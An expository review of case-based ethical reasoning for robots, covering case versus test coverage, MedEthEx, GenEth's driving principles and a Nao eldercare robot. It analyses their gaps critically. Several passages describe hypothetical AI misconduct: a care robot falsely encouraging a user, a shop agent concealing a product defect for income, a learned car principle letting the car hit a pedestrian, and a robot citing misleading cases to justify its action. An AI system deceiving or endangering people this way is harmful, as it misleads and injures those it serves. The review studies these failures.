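# Coverage and testing of case-based ethical reasoning systems for robots

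## How robots decide from past cases, and what it means to cover a situation

In case-based ethical reasoning, a robot or computer program chooses an acceptable action by comparing the situation it faces with situations that people have already judged. The method belongs to machine ethics, a field that draws on computer science and moral philosophy to study how machines should treat people and tries to build machines that treat them that way. Researchers have applied the method to written dilemmas since the 1990s, and more recently to care robots. Designers can collect only a limited number of judgements, and a robot in someone's home will meet situations that nobody has judged. The method's usefulness therefore depends largely on how many new situations a few judged ones can cover, and on whether anyone has identified the limits of that coverage.

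A robot watching an older adult practise sorting pills must decide what to say when the user makes a mistake and gets frustrated. An accurate assessment may lead the user to abandon the training, while after false encouragement they may well carry on with a wrong idea of a skill their health depends on. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that makes this choice by consulting the answers people gave in surveys.

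A *case* is a described situation together with the *verdict*, the action that people judged right in it. Here the verdict is either "encourage falsely" or "assess accurately". The *case base* is the stored collection of cases. To compare situations, the robot needs to describe them all using the same set of properties, called *features*. Chen and colleagues use two features, the user's performance (acceptable or poor) and the user's mood (calm or frustrated). The description leaves out everything else about the person, the pills and the room.

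### From an old case to a new situation

Case-based reasoning was in use well before it was applied to ethics. Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, a question-answering program built at Yale in the early 1980s, is usually counted as the first case-based reasoner. Its cases were the travels and meetings of an American secretary of state. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) sets out the cycle that most later descriptions follow. The program *retrieves* the stored case most like the present situation and *reuses* its verdict as a proposal. A person or another part of the program checks the proposal and *revises* it if it does not fit. The program then *retains* the new situation and its corrected verdict as another case.

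With the frustrated user, the robot might retrieve a case in which people approved of false encouragement and propose to praise the result. A carer who sees that the box is about to go into real use could change this to "praise the effort, then point out the mistake", and the robot would store the change. This requires a carer to be present. Watson and Marir (1994), in *Case-based reasoning*, observed that the cycle rarely ran without human intervention, because many tools only retrieved and reused cases and left the revising to the people who managed the case base. The pill-sorting design also goes straight from the retrieved case to an action, although Chen and colleagues expect that later versions could add cases as they go. The design is hardly a typical case-based reasoner by Aamodt and Plaza's standards, since they expect richly described cases and some adaptation of old solutions.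 They use the term "instance-based reasoning" for the simpler kind that matches short lists of features. They warn that it needs a relatively large number of instances to make up for its lack of background knowledge, whereas ethical case bases tend to be small.

A stored case can reach beyond itself in three ways. One is *similarity*, where the new situation takes the verdict of the case nearest to it. A common measure scores each feature for how well it matches, multiplies the score by a weight, and adds up:

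$$S(\text{new},\text{old})=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}(\text{new}_i,\text{old}_i)$$

Suppose the case base holds two cases: a frustrated user with poor performance, whom the robot should encourage, and a calm user with acceptable performance, who should hear the truth. Now a calm user performs poorly. Each stored case matches the new one on one of the two features, so with equal weights they tie. Doubling the weight on mood makes the robot tell the truth, while doubling the weight on performance makes it deceive the user with encouragement. The two cases don't determine which weights are right. Watson and Marir, writing about ordinary technical applications, call setting the weights the biggest problem with this kind of matching. In an ethical system, each weight is also a moral judgement that somebody made, perhaps without noticing.

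Another way is to learn a *principle*, a general rule that says which of two actions is preferable, from several cases. A program might extract from a dozen verdicts on encouragement the rule that deception is acceptable only when the mistake can do no harm and the user would otherwise give up. The rule then applies to any situation the features can describe, including ones quite unlike the original dozen. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) derives such principles through a dialogue between a program and ethicists.

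Designers can instead treat the cases as *precedents*, earlier decisions with which later ones must be consistent, as in law. If people ruled that the robot must not hide a harmless mistake from a frustrated user, letting it hide a dangerous mistake from the same user would be hard to reconcile with that ruling. Precedents settle a new situation when one possible answer would contradict an earlier decision, and otherwise leave it open. Programs that use precedents do not always give one answer. HYPO, an early legal system that Aamodt and Plaza describe, used past cases to build arguments for both sides of a dispute.

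### Why designers chose cases

The usual alternative to deciding from past cases is to program a moral theory or a set of rules, and the usual objection is that people don't agree on which one to use. Chen and colleagues start from this lack of agreement. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, a design paper on a similar problem, likewise finds no consensus on moral principles among the public or philosophers. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out a practical drawback of rules in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. A machine follows its rules strictly, so every exception has to be written into the rule, which makes the rule extremely long.

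People seem to agree more readily about particular verdicts than about the principles behind them. The best-known evidence comes from a commission that drew up recommendations in the 1970s for protecting human subjects in medical research. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, reported that the eleven commissioners usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations. But when they asked which principles lay behind a recommendation, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes Toulmin's conclusion that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Anderson and Anderson build on the same pattern. According to their project site, Machine Ethics, the first step of their method is to find cases where people generally agree on the preferable action.

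This is a decent reason to begin with cases, but it rests on one staff member's recollection of one commission, and it has limits that matter for coverage. Benjamin also describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. The committee never agreed, and it left the decision to patient and clinician. If designers keep only the cases on which everyone agrees, their case base will have the fewest cases on the questions where a robot most needs help. People can also agree on a wrong verdict; Tolmeijer and colleagues recall how widely people once accepted slavery. Choosing the features also brings back some theory, because whoever decides that mood counts and the user's own wishes do not has already taken a moral position.

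### Case coverage and test coverage

A robot can "cover" a situation in two senses. *Case coverage* is the share of describable situations for which the system's cases give a verdict. A system that describes situations using two features, each with two values, can describe four situations. If its cases give a verdict for three of them, case coverage is 75%. *Test coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations in which someone has tested the system. If the set is these four situations and researchers have run the robot in two of them, test coverage is 50%.

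Either figure can be high while the other is low. A robot with a verdict for all four situations may never have been tested outside the laboratory. Another may have passed a trial in every situation on a list of twenty, but if its designers took all twenty from its own case base, the trials show little more than that the retrieval software works.

Case coverage is also easy to inflate. A robot that always follows the nearest case will return a verdict for every situation it can describe, even if its case base holds only one case, so its case coverage is always 100%. The figure becomes informative once the designers set a minimum similarity below which the robot must report that it has no answer. Even then, a verdict may be wrong. Test coverage has the same limitation, since it counts the situations tested whether or not the robot got them right.

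### Three ways a situation goes uncovered

If the user said this morning that they always want to hear about their mistakes, most people would think this changes what the robot should do. But the robot has no feature for this preference, so it records only a frustrated user with poor performance, finds a stored case that matches perfectly, and offers false praise without flagging a problem. Case coverage cannot reveal this gap because it counts only situations that the system can describe, but a test can if the testers wrote its situations without looking at the robot's feature list.

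Adding a feature for the user's request would help here, but adding more cases of the same kind would not, since they would leave out the request too. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations to judge, so two features give four situations and ten give 1,024. Somebody also has to go back to the people who judged the old cases, because they did so without knowing about the new feature. It is also hard to know when to stop adding features. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* raises the frame problem, the difficulty of sorting relevant from irrelevant information, as an objection to programming ethics from general principles, but anyone choosing features for a case base faces it too. Moral particularists, philosophers who doubt that general principles fit every situation, would add that a feature may count for an action in one setting and against it in another.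 For example, frustration may be a reason to encourage someone who is practising with sweets, but a reason to stop the session if the pills are real.

The gap is easier to see when *the features can express the situation but no case is relevant to it*. For example, if the survey asked only about frustrated users and today's user is calm, the robot can describe the user but has no judgement on which to base a decision. Adding a case closes the gap, but the difficulty is what the robot does until then.

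*Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009) describes one way to act when no past case offers a guide, using an imagined shop as its example. A software seller looks for an earlier sale like the present one. If it finds none, or only one marked unethical, it picks an action that serves its goal of increasing income. In the example, a customer wants an item with certain properties, the shop has one that differs in a single property, and the seller conceals the difference. Afterwards the customer reports average pleasure (0.6) of average duration (0.6) and high displeasure (0.8) of low duration (0.4). The program multiplies each feeling by its duration and subtracts the displeasure from the pleasure, which gives 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04. That falls in the lowest band of its scale, "full unethical", so the program stores the sale as something to avoid. The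 case base gains this case only after a customer has been misled. A care robot designed the same way, with the goal of keeping people in training, would flatter its first calm user and learn only afterwards whether that was ethical.

Finally, *the cases that bear on a situation may conflict*. For example, one ethicist may approve of giving false encouragement to a frustrated user who is performing poorly, while another forbids it in the same situation. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping separate sets of cases for ordinary adults and for each of five ethical theories, among them utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. A person chooses one set before the robot starts work, so the robot doesn't have to resolve conflicts between theories. Respondents within one set can still disagree.

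Some conflicts between ethicists' verdicts arise because the case description lacks a feature. If one ethicist pictured a practice box and the other pictured tonight's heart tablets, adding a feature for the risk of harm would reconcile their verdicts. If both pictured the same thing, the disagreement is genuine, and another fifty cases may only document it more thoroughly. Some writers hold that a machine should not act on its own where people have reached no consensus. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to act is also a moral choice. The pill-sorting robot illustrates their point, since staying silent after a mistake leaves the user uncorrected.

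### How researchers built and tested the early systems

The most useful count of early work is a 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, though it is now dated. They searched eight library databases and selected 49 papers describing 48 machines, counting software as well as robots. Case-based reasoning was among the least used techniques. By their classification, three systems relied on it alone and a fourth combined it with rules. One of the three, Truth-Teller (1994), compared written dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, the same question the pill-sorting robot faces. Another, SIROCCO (2003), took a new problem in engineering ethics and returned similar past cases and the relevant provisions of a professional code. Both gave their output to a person, who then decided.

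Over half the papers in the survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that example scenarios do not cover all possible situations. The remaining papers used either tests against some standard or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. The small case-based group did better than the field as a whole. The survey lists Truth-Teller and SIROCCO as tested against experts and the combined system as tested against lay people. However, four systems are too few to support strong conclusions. The survey may also have missed some tests, because it kept only the fullest paper when a group had published several on similar systems.

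According to Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), researchers often tested a system by giving it a dilemma, and counted the implementation as a success if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. Such a test covers one situation, or a handful, out of a set that nobody had defined. Nallur's standard is much stricter. He calls a system "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer did not anticipate, and he doubts that rules fixed in advance can achieve this. One early medical adviser learned general rules from training cases and made recommendations to nurses, but it was a proof of concept that its makers never tried out with users on site.

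The counts in the 2020 survey predate the use of language models in this field. A newer review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), does not update them for case-based systems because it covers only systems that learn from rewards and penalties. In 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for checking whether an ethical machine worked as it should, and no consensus on what its correct output would be. They asked researchers to collect the common kinds of cases in each domain, together with answers that experts in the domain accept.

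## GenEth: learning a general principle from a few judged dilemmas

A program that learns an ethical principle from a handful of judged cases can then apply it to thousands of situations that no ethicist has considered. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on this approach since the mid-2000s. They build on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several duties at once, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that each duty binds them unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular situation. The Andersons try to learn a procedure for deciding this from verdicts that ethicists agree on.

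### MedEthEx: four cases in a space of 18

The first result was MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The choice involves three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For each duty, the program then subtracts one action's score from the other's. The result, called the *duty differential*, is how much more one action satisfies that duty than the other.

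In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on harm, −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, so the differentials for accepting are −4, −4 and +3. Accepting is still right because the decision is fully the patient's own.

The other three patients make decisions that are less than fully autonomous. One turns down medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. The doctor should accept this refusal because so little is at stake. Another has incurable cancer, has convinced himself he doesn't have it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The last has a large growth on his face and refuses simple surgery, which his doctor attributes to depression. The doctor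 should try again to change these two patients' minds.

MedEthEx learned from the four verdicts that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. Only 18 combinations of scores can arise in this dilemma. A hand check of all 18 shows that the rule gives exactly one verdict for each, accepting the refusal in 11 and challenging it in seven.

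Four cases are enough because the dilemma has only 18 possible combinations. The harm at stake has three levels (none, some, severe), the benefit also has three, and the refusal either is or is not fully autonomous. It also helps that harm and benefit always count in favour of trying again, while autonomy always counts in favour of accepting the refusal. Accepting is right in the antibiotic case, where the refusal is fully autonomous and the most harm and benefit are at stake, so it must also be right in the eight other fully autonomous refusals, where less is at stake. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference. By the same reasoning, the other three cases settle seven combinations, including their own. The remaining two are refusals that are not fully autonomous, where treatment would prevent harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. Applying the rule to them means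 trying again, which is a sensible guess.

The MedEthEx rule is less well supported outside this dilemma. Each differential can run from −4 to +4, so three duties allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. In 151 of them, the rule ranks each action above the other, though none of these can arise when a patient refuses treatment. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the region a learned rule covers can be "somewhat speculative" until someone finds a counterexample.

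They also explain why they did not give each duty a weight and add up the weighted differentials, as a similarity measure does with features. Weights cannot reproduce these verdicts, as two of the training cases show. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Accepting wins in the antibiotic case only if $3a > 4h + 4b$. In the chemotherapy case the differentials for trying again are +2, +2 and −2, so trying again wins only if $h + b > a$, which means $4h + 4b > 4a$. Together these require $3a > 4a$, which no positive weight satisfies.

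### How GenEth describes a dilemma

GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, builds up its duties and scales from scratch in a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters cases one at a time. In MedEthEx, the designers fixed both beforehand.

GenEth stores a feature as an integer, positive if the action has the feature and negative if the action lacks it, with larger numbers for higher degrees. Each feature has a duty to maximise or minimise it. If an action involves one degree of harm, it scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm. GenEth uses the ethicist's verdicts to infer whether a feature should be maximised or minimised, then prompts for confirmation. That choice then stays fixed, which is awkward for features that count in favour of an action in one setting and against it in another.

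An action is then just a list of duty scores, and a case is a list of duty differentials between two actions. In a *positive case* GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It also generates a *negative case* by swapping the two actions, which reverses every sign. A principle *p* is a test on a pair of actions that comes out true if the first is ethically preferable to the second:

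$$p(a_1,a_2)\iff(\Delta d_1\ge v_{1,1}\wedge\dots\wedge\Delta d_n\ge v_{n,1})\ \vee\ \dots\ \vee\ (\Delta d_1\ge v_{1,m}\wedge\dots\wedge\Delta d_n\ge v_{n,m})$$

Here $\Delta d_i$ is the differential on duty *i*, and each bracket is a *clause*, a set of lower bounds, one for each duty. A pair of actions passes a clause if every differential reaches its bound, and it passes the principle if it passes at least one clause.

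GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. It looks for bounds that make a rule *complete*, meaning it covers all the positive examples, and *consistent*, meaning it covers none of the negative ones.

### Learning from four driving cases

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with a car that can take over from its driver. The driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the car must decide whether to take control. The ethicist ends up with five features, each with a duty to maximise it: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. These are the first four cases, with the differentials in favour of the right action:

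| Case | Situation | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | Do not take control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Do not take control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
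| 4 | A bale of hay is ahead, a car is close behind, the driver cannot change lanes and starts to brake | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |

A positive number in the harm column means the right action prevents more harm. In Case 4, taking control scores +2 on this duty and leaving the driver in control scores −2, so the differential is +4.

GenEth starts with every bound at its lowest value, so every case passes, including the negative ones. It then raises the bounds one step at a time. For Case 1, one step is enough. The positive case has +2 on autonomy and the negative case has −2, so an autonomy bound of −1 accepts the first and rejects the second. GenEth raises the bound no further because it looks for the most general principle that fits the cases.

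The negative case of Case 2 has +2 on autonomy and −2 on lane, so it wrongly passes the bound GenEth just learned. GenEth excludes it by adding a lower bound of −1 on lane to the clause. The positive Case 2 fails that clause because it has −2 on autonomy, so GenEth adds another clause that accepts any action better at staying in lane by at least 1. Case 3 introduces two new features, speed and harm, but the principle already handles it, so GenEth leaves the principle unchanged.

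Case 4 needs a wider scale for collisions and for harm. Its negative case has −4 on harm and passes the clause that contains the autonomy bound, so GenEth adds a harm bound of −3, just high enough to stop it. The positive case needs a clause of its own, and GenEth settles on a collision bound of 1. The four-case principle now ranks one action above another if

$$\Delta\text{lane}\ge 1\ \ \text{or}\ \ \Delta\text{collision}\ge 1\ \ \text{or}\ \ (\Delta\text{lane}\ge -1\ \text{and}\ \Delta\text{autonomy}\ge -1\ \text{and}\ \Delta\text{harm}\ge -3).$$

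We can call these the lane clause, the collision clause and the autonomy clause. Speed is omitted because any bound the clauses set on it is always met.

Other principles would have fitted the four cases equally well. GenEth could have covered Case 4 with a harm bound of 1 instead of the collision bound, since no negative case has a positive harm differential. The verdicts give no reason to prefer the collision bound, although most people would say that Case 4 is urgent because the driver is in danger. Anderson and colleagues had already observed of MedEthEx that other sets of clauses could cover the same cases, and that their program tended to limit as few duties as possible.

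### When two cases contradict each other

GenEth can also reveal when its description of a situation is too crude. It treats two cases as contradictory if they have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the situations must differ in some way that the description leaves out, so the ethicist has to add a feature or widen the scale of an existing one.

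An earlier paper on GenEth by Anderson and Anderson illustrates this process with a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot must decide whether to notify an overseer when the patient does not take it. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, so the robot should notify the overseer. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the robot should not. The ethicist describes this case with one new feature, benefit, which favours notifying. GenEth rejects the description because an action cannot be preferable if it is no better on any duty. It prompts the ethicist for a reason not to notify, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

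In the next case, the medicine would clear up a patient's debilitating symptoms, and the robot should notify. With only one degree of benefit on the scale, this case has the same scores as the one about comfort but the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale to two degrees. In the last case, a patient who would gain only a small benefit does not respond to the reminder at all. The robot should notify, but the scores match those of the patient who said no. A wider scale would not capture this difference, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction.

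This can remedy missing features, which case coverage cannot reveal, but only if somebody enters two cases that look identical to GenEth and receive opposite verdicts. The case of the patient who stays silent exposed the missing feature only because the ethicist thought of it. GenEth helps by prompting for cases, such as ones that reverse an earlier verdict or involve duties not yet in the principle. But it cannot detect a contradiction with a case that nobody has entered, and the four driving cases do not contradict each other.

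### Trying the principle on two new cases

Anderson and Anderson list two more driving cases, which can be used to test what GenEth had learned from the first four. In Case 5, the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason. In Case 6, a person is standing in front of the car, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake, and time is running out. In both cases, the ethicist judged that the car should take control.

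The differentials for taking control in Case 5 are −2 on autonomy, +4 on speed and 0 on everything else. Taking control fails the lane and collision clauses, which both need at least 1, and the autonomy clause, because −2 is below −1. Not taking control has the same differentials with the signs reversed, so it passes the autonomy clause with +2 on autonomy and 0 on lane and harm. Under the four-case principle, the speeding driver therefore stays in control.

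In Case 6, taking control has differentials of −2 on autonomy and +2 on harm, and it fails all three clauses for the same reasons. Not taking control has a differential of −2 on harm, above the bound of −3, so it passes. Under the principle, the driver stays in control and the car hits the person.

Case 5 is perhaps excusable, since only one earlier case involved speeding and it pointed the other way. Case 6 is worse, because the principle does have a harm bound. GenEth set that bound at −3 to exclude a single negative case at −4, so the principle still allows anything milder. If the ethicist had scored Case 6 at +3 on harm, the verdict would have been the same, and at +4 the principle would have given no ranking. The four-case principle never prefers taking control solely because it would prevent harm, however great the harm.

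The result also depends on the scoring. Anderson and Anderson treat a collision as damage to vehicles, so they give hitting a person a collision score of 0. If the ethicist had scored hitting a person as a collision that taking control would prevent, taking control would have passed the collision clause. But not taking control would still have passed the autonomy clause, so the principle would have ranked each action above the other and provided no basis for preferring to take control.

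### Counting every combination

Two cases could be due to chance, but the four-case principle is simple enough to check against every combination of differentials it can test. Collision and harm each range from −4 to +4 (nine values), and lane and autonomy each range from −2 to +2 (five values). The principle does not use speed, so there are 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 = 2,025 combinations. The Andersons publish no such count, so the figures here are calculated from their printed principle.

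| Result for the two actions | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One action ranks above the other | 706 | 34.9% |
| Each action ranks above the other | 1,317 | 65.0% |
| Neither ranks above the other | 2 | 0.1% |

By symmetry, each action fails the principle in 355 of the 2,025 combinations. Both fail in only two, where the actions are equal on lane and collision, and one prevents the most harm possible but respects autonomy the least. Exactly one action therefore fails in 2 × (355 − 2) = 706 combinations, and both pass in the remaining 1,317.

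One can read a two-way ranking as a tie. Anderson and Anderson describe GenEth's starting principle, which is true for every pair, as making all actions equally preferable. On that reading, the four-case principle has a case coverage of 99.9%, but the verdict is a tie for almost two thirds of the combinations. If only a one-way preference counts as a verdict, case coverage is about 35%.

Some of the ties are hard to defend. Suppose two actions differ only in that one wrecks the car. The principle ranks the safer action higher under the collision clause, but it also ranks the action that wrecks the car higher under the autonomy clause, which sets no limit on collisions. In 158 of the 1,317 two-way combinations, one action is at least as good as the other on all four duties and better on at least one. If an ethicist entered a verdict for the worse action, GenEth would reject it, because it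 checks that the preferred action is better on some duty. The Andersons describe this check for verdicts that people enter, but not for those that the learned principle produces.

The count gives all combinations equal weight, and many of them may never occur on a road. The four-case principle is also only a step in a worked example, and nobody proposed using it in a car. GenEth learned a longer principle from all six cases. An action is now preferable if it prevents more harm by at least 1, or if it reduces speeding by at least 1 and is no more than 1 worse on harm. The autonomy clause has tighter limits. The new principle necessarily decides cases 5 and 6 correctly, because they are now training cases.

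There are still ties, though. Speed now counts and has nine possible values, which makes 18,225 combinations. By the same calculation, 12,995 of them (71%) get a two-way ranking. The share rose because an action can now pass by being better on any one of lane, collision or harm, regardless of the other two. If the car could avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, swerving would pass on harm, but staying in lane would also pass, on lane-keeping. A further case could correct this, but someone would have to think of it. The action that wrecks the car still passes too.

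In their 2006 paper, Anderson and colleagues required a good ethical theory to be complete, giving an answer in any dilemma one might face, and consistent, never calling the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. GenEth's principles are complete and consistent only in the sense used in machine learning, which concerns the training cases. The four-case principle met that standard but still allowed a driver to run someone over.

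Neither driving principle is transitive, which is an additional problem when a robot has more than two options. Anderson and Anderson, however, describe a principle as transitive, so that a robot can use it to sort a list of actions. Suppose three actions are equal on every duty except autonomy, where they score −1, 0 and +1. Under both principles, the action scoring −1 ranks above the one scoring 0, and the one scoring 0 ranks above the one scoring +1, because a differential of −1 meets the bound. But the action scoring −1 does not rank above the one scoring +1, because a differential of −2 is too low. A sorting program that relies on transitivity could return a different order depending on which pairs it compares.

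### Provisional verdicts

The Andersons write that a learned principle can help in "making provisional determinations about untested cases", but they do not claim that it is right about everything it covers. They note that six cases do not capture everything an assisted-driving system would have to handle, and that more cases would probably refine the result. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, repeat these points with the same six cases.

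The earlier GenEth paper shows how a principle can fail on an untested case. With a single duty, a lower bound of −1 is enough to exclude a negative case whose differential is −2. But two actions that satisfy the duty equally have a differential of 0, which is above the bound, so each counts as preferable to the other. The paper solves this by counting such ties as negative cases and raising the bound to 1. The Andersons' later driving principles still contain a clause in which every bound is negative, so they still rank each of two identical actions above the other.

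Calling the principle "provisional" is fair advice to ethicists who are developing it. An ethicist who sees the four-case answer to Case 6 will reject it, enter the right verdict and let GenEth learn again. GenEth's prompts might even elicit some missing cases. After four cases no clause limits speed, so a request for cases about a missing duty could well produce something like Case 5. Such a request is less likely to produce Case 6, because harm and autonomy already appear together in a clause.

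In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson describe a design for a robot that uses a principle to choose its actions, which they prototyped on a small humanoid robot. The robot scores its possible actions, sorts them by the principle and carries out the most preferable one, or any one of them if several tie. It works without an ethicist present, and the procedure does not distinguish verdicts that ethicists have checked from those they have not, so the robot acts on both in the same way.

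The Andersons see an advantage in tracing each clause to the cases behind it, because a robot can then cite those cases to justify its actions. In Case 6 the citation would have been misleading. The clause that favours leaving the driver in control covers Cases 1 and 3, so the car would have cited the cases of a driver who steered safely around an object and another who was rushing a passenger to hospital.

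The training cases could, however, be used to warn a robot when a preference doesn't follow from them. If an action does at least as well on every duty as the right action did in some training case, the commonsense inference from MedEthEx implies that it is right too. This inference settles 16 of 18 combinations in the treatment dilemma. In the driving example, assuming the two actions do not differ on speed, the first four cases settle 414 of 2,025 combinations, or about 20%. All 414 are among the 706 with a one-way preference. The other 292 preferences, including the one in Case 6, depend on where GenEth happened to stop raising its bounds. A robot could check for such preferences before acting and hand those decisions to a person, although a car with only seconds to brake would need a safe default instead.

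As a safeguard, the Andersons propose that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. This would not have helped the person in front of the car, because ethicists would almost certainly agree that the car should not keep going.

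## Eldercare robots tested against the judgement of ethicists

The small humanoid in the Andersons' prototype was a Nao. They later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute on a version that looks after an older person. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes it both in simulation and as a real robot. The Nao's task is harder than the dilemmas GenEth learned from, because it has six actions to choose from instead of two and, with no ethicist to score the actions, has to work out their duty values from what it senses.

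### From perceptions to an action

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains how the robot decides. The robot first reduces its sensor data, and any information entered in advance, to ten yes-or-no *perceptions*. Two concern the battery (low, fully charged) and three concern medicine (a reminder is due, the robot has given it, the patient has refused). The other five record whether the patient has been immobile for a long time, the robot has engaged the patient, the patient is failing to interact, the robot has given a warning, and the patient has ignored it.

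A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, turns the robot's perceptions into a score for each action on each duty. The program learns the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplies. The robot then uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs and rank them, and carries out the highest-ranked one.

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for a while, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task. It has seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility.

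The table combines two sets of scores to show how the sorting works when the situation changes. The slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, give scores under which reminding comes first, which fits a moment when a reminder has just fallen due. Liao and colleagues give the scores for a later moment, when the robot is fully charged and has reminded the patient, who has refused. Arrows mark the values that change. The table omits non-interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0 both times.

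| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 → 0 | +1 | 0 → −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 → 4 |
| Remind | +1 → −1 | −1 | 0 → −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 → 6 |
| Engage | −1 → 0 | −1 | 0 → −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 → 5 |
| Warn | −1 → 0 | 0 | 0 → +1 | −1 | −1 | 5 → 1 |
| Notify | −1 → 0 | 0 | 0 → +1 | −1 | −2 | 6 → 2 |
| Wait for a task | −1 → 0 | −1 | 0 → −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 → 3 |

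Liao and colleagues print the order after the refusal. The full order before the refusal is calculated from their ten-clause principle.

Before the refusal, reminding is 2 points better on commitments than each of the five alternatives. One of the ten clauses is met when an action is at least 1 point better than another on commitments, no worse on harm or immobility, at most 3 points worse on readiness and at most 2 points worse on good. Reminding meets this clause against all five alternatives. None of them meets any clause against reminding, because every clause requires an action to be less than 2 points worse on commitments.

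The refusal changes only two columns. Reminding again now breaks a commitment, and every action except warning and notifying allows some harm. Another clause accepts an action that is at least 1 better on harm, however much it intrudes on autonomy, so warning and notifying now rank above the other four. They differ only on autonomy, where warning is 1 better, so the robot warns.

In both situations, exactly one action in each of the 15 pairs is preferred to the other, and these preferences form a consistent order, so the sorting problem that the driving principles could cause does not arise.

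### Where the duty values come from

The principle's only input is the scores that the tree produces from the robot's perceptions of the patient and its own state. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, a quarter of which are impossible because the battery would be both low and fully charged. The tree returns scores for all the others, including any that the ethicist never considered, so case coverage is complete apart from ties. But the robot now generalises from examples twice, once in the tree and once in the principle, and the principle cannot correct a wrong score.

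The tree also cannot distinguish some situations, because none of the ten perceptions records what the medicine is for. A patient who refuses insulin and a patient who refuses something that would make them slightly more comfortable produce the same perception values, so the tree gives both refusals the same scores. In the Andersons' earlier medication dilemma, the difference between these two kinds of refusal reversed the verdict. An ethicist can teach GenEth the distinction, but the robot needs an eleventh perception to apply it.

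The robot's perceptions are also often unreliable, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. They propose extra rules for drawing inferences from perceptions and dealing with contradictions among them. With these rules, the robot would detect an error if its battery appeared both low and full. But if it misheard "I'll take it in a minute" as a refusal and threatened to report the patient, the rules would probably not reveal the mistake, because nothing else the robot perceived would contradict it.

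Much of the field has the same weakness. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) reviewed the main implemented systems that reason explicitly about ethics, including GenEth and its use with the Nao. They found that the systems in the published case studies either gathered evidence by very simple means or relied on an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the ethical information. Of the Nao's duties, they point out, readiness depends mainly on battery charge, which a robot can measure, while "good" is far more abstract. Simulating the next few seconds may predict a collision but won't reveal a threat to someone's autonomy.

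Dennis and Fisher propose giving each ethical feature its own component for gathering evidence and having a central "arbiter" weigh the results. Engineers could then check the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this architecture solves none of the problems they list, though it does make clear which component has to solve them.

### Adding a task

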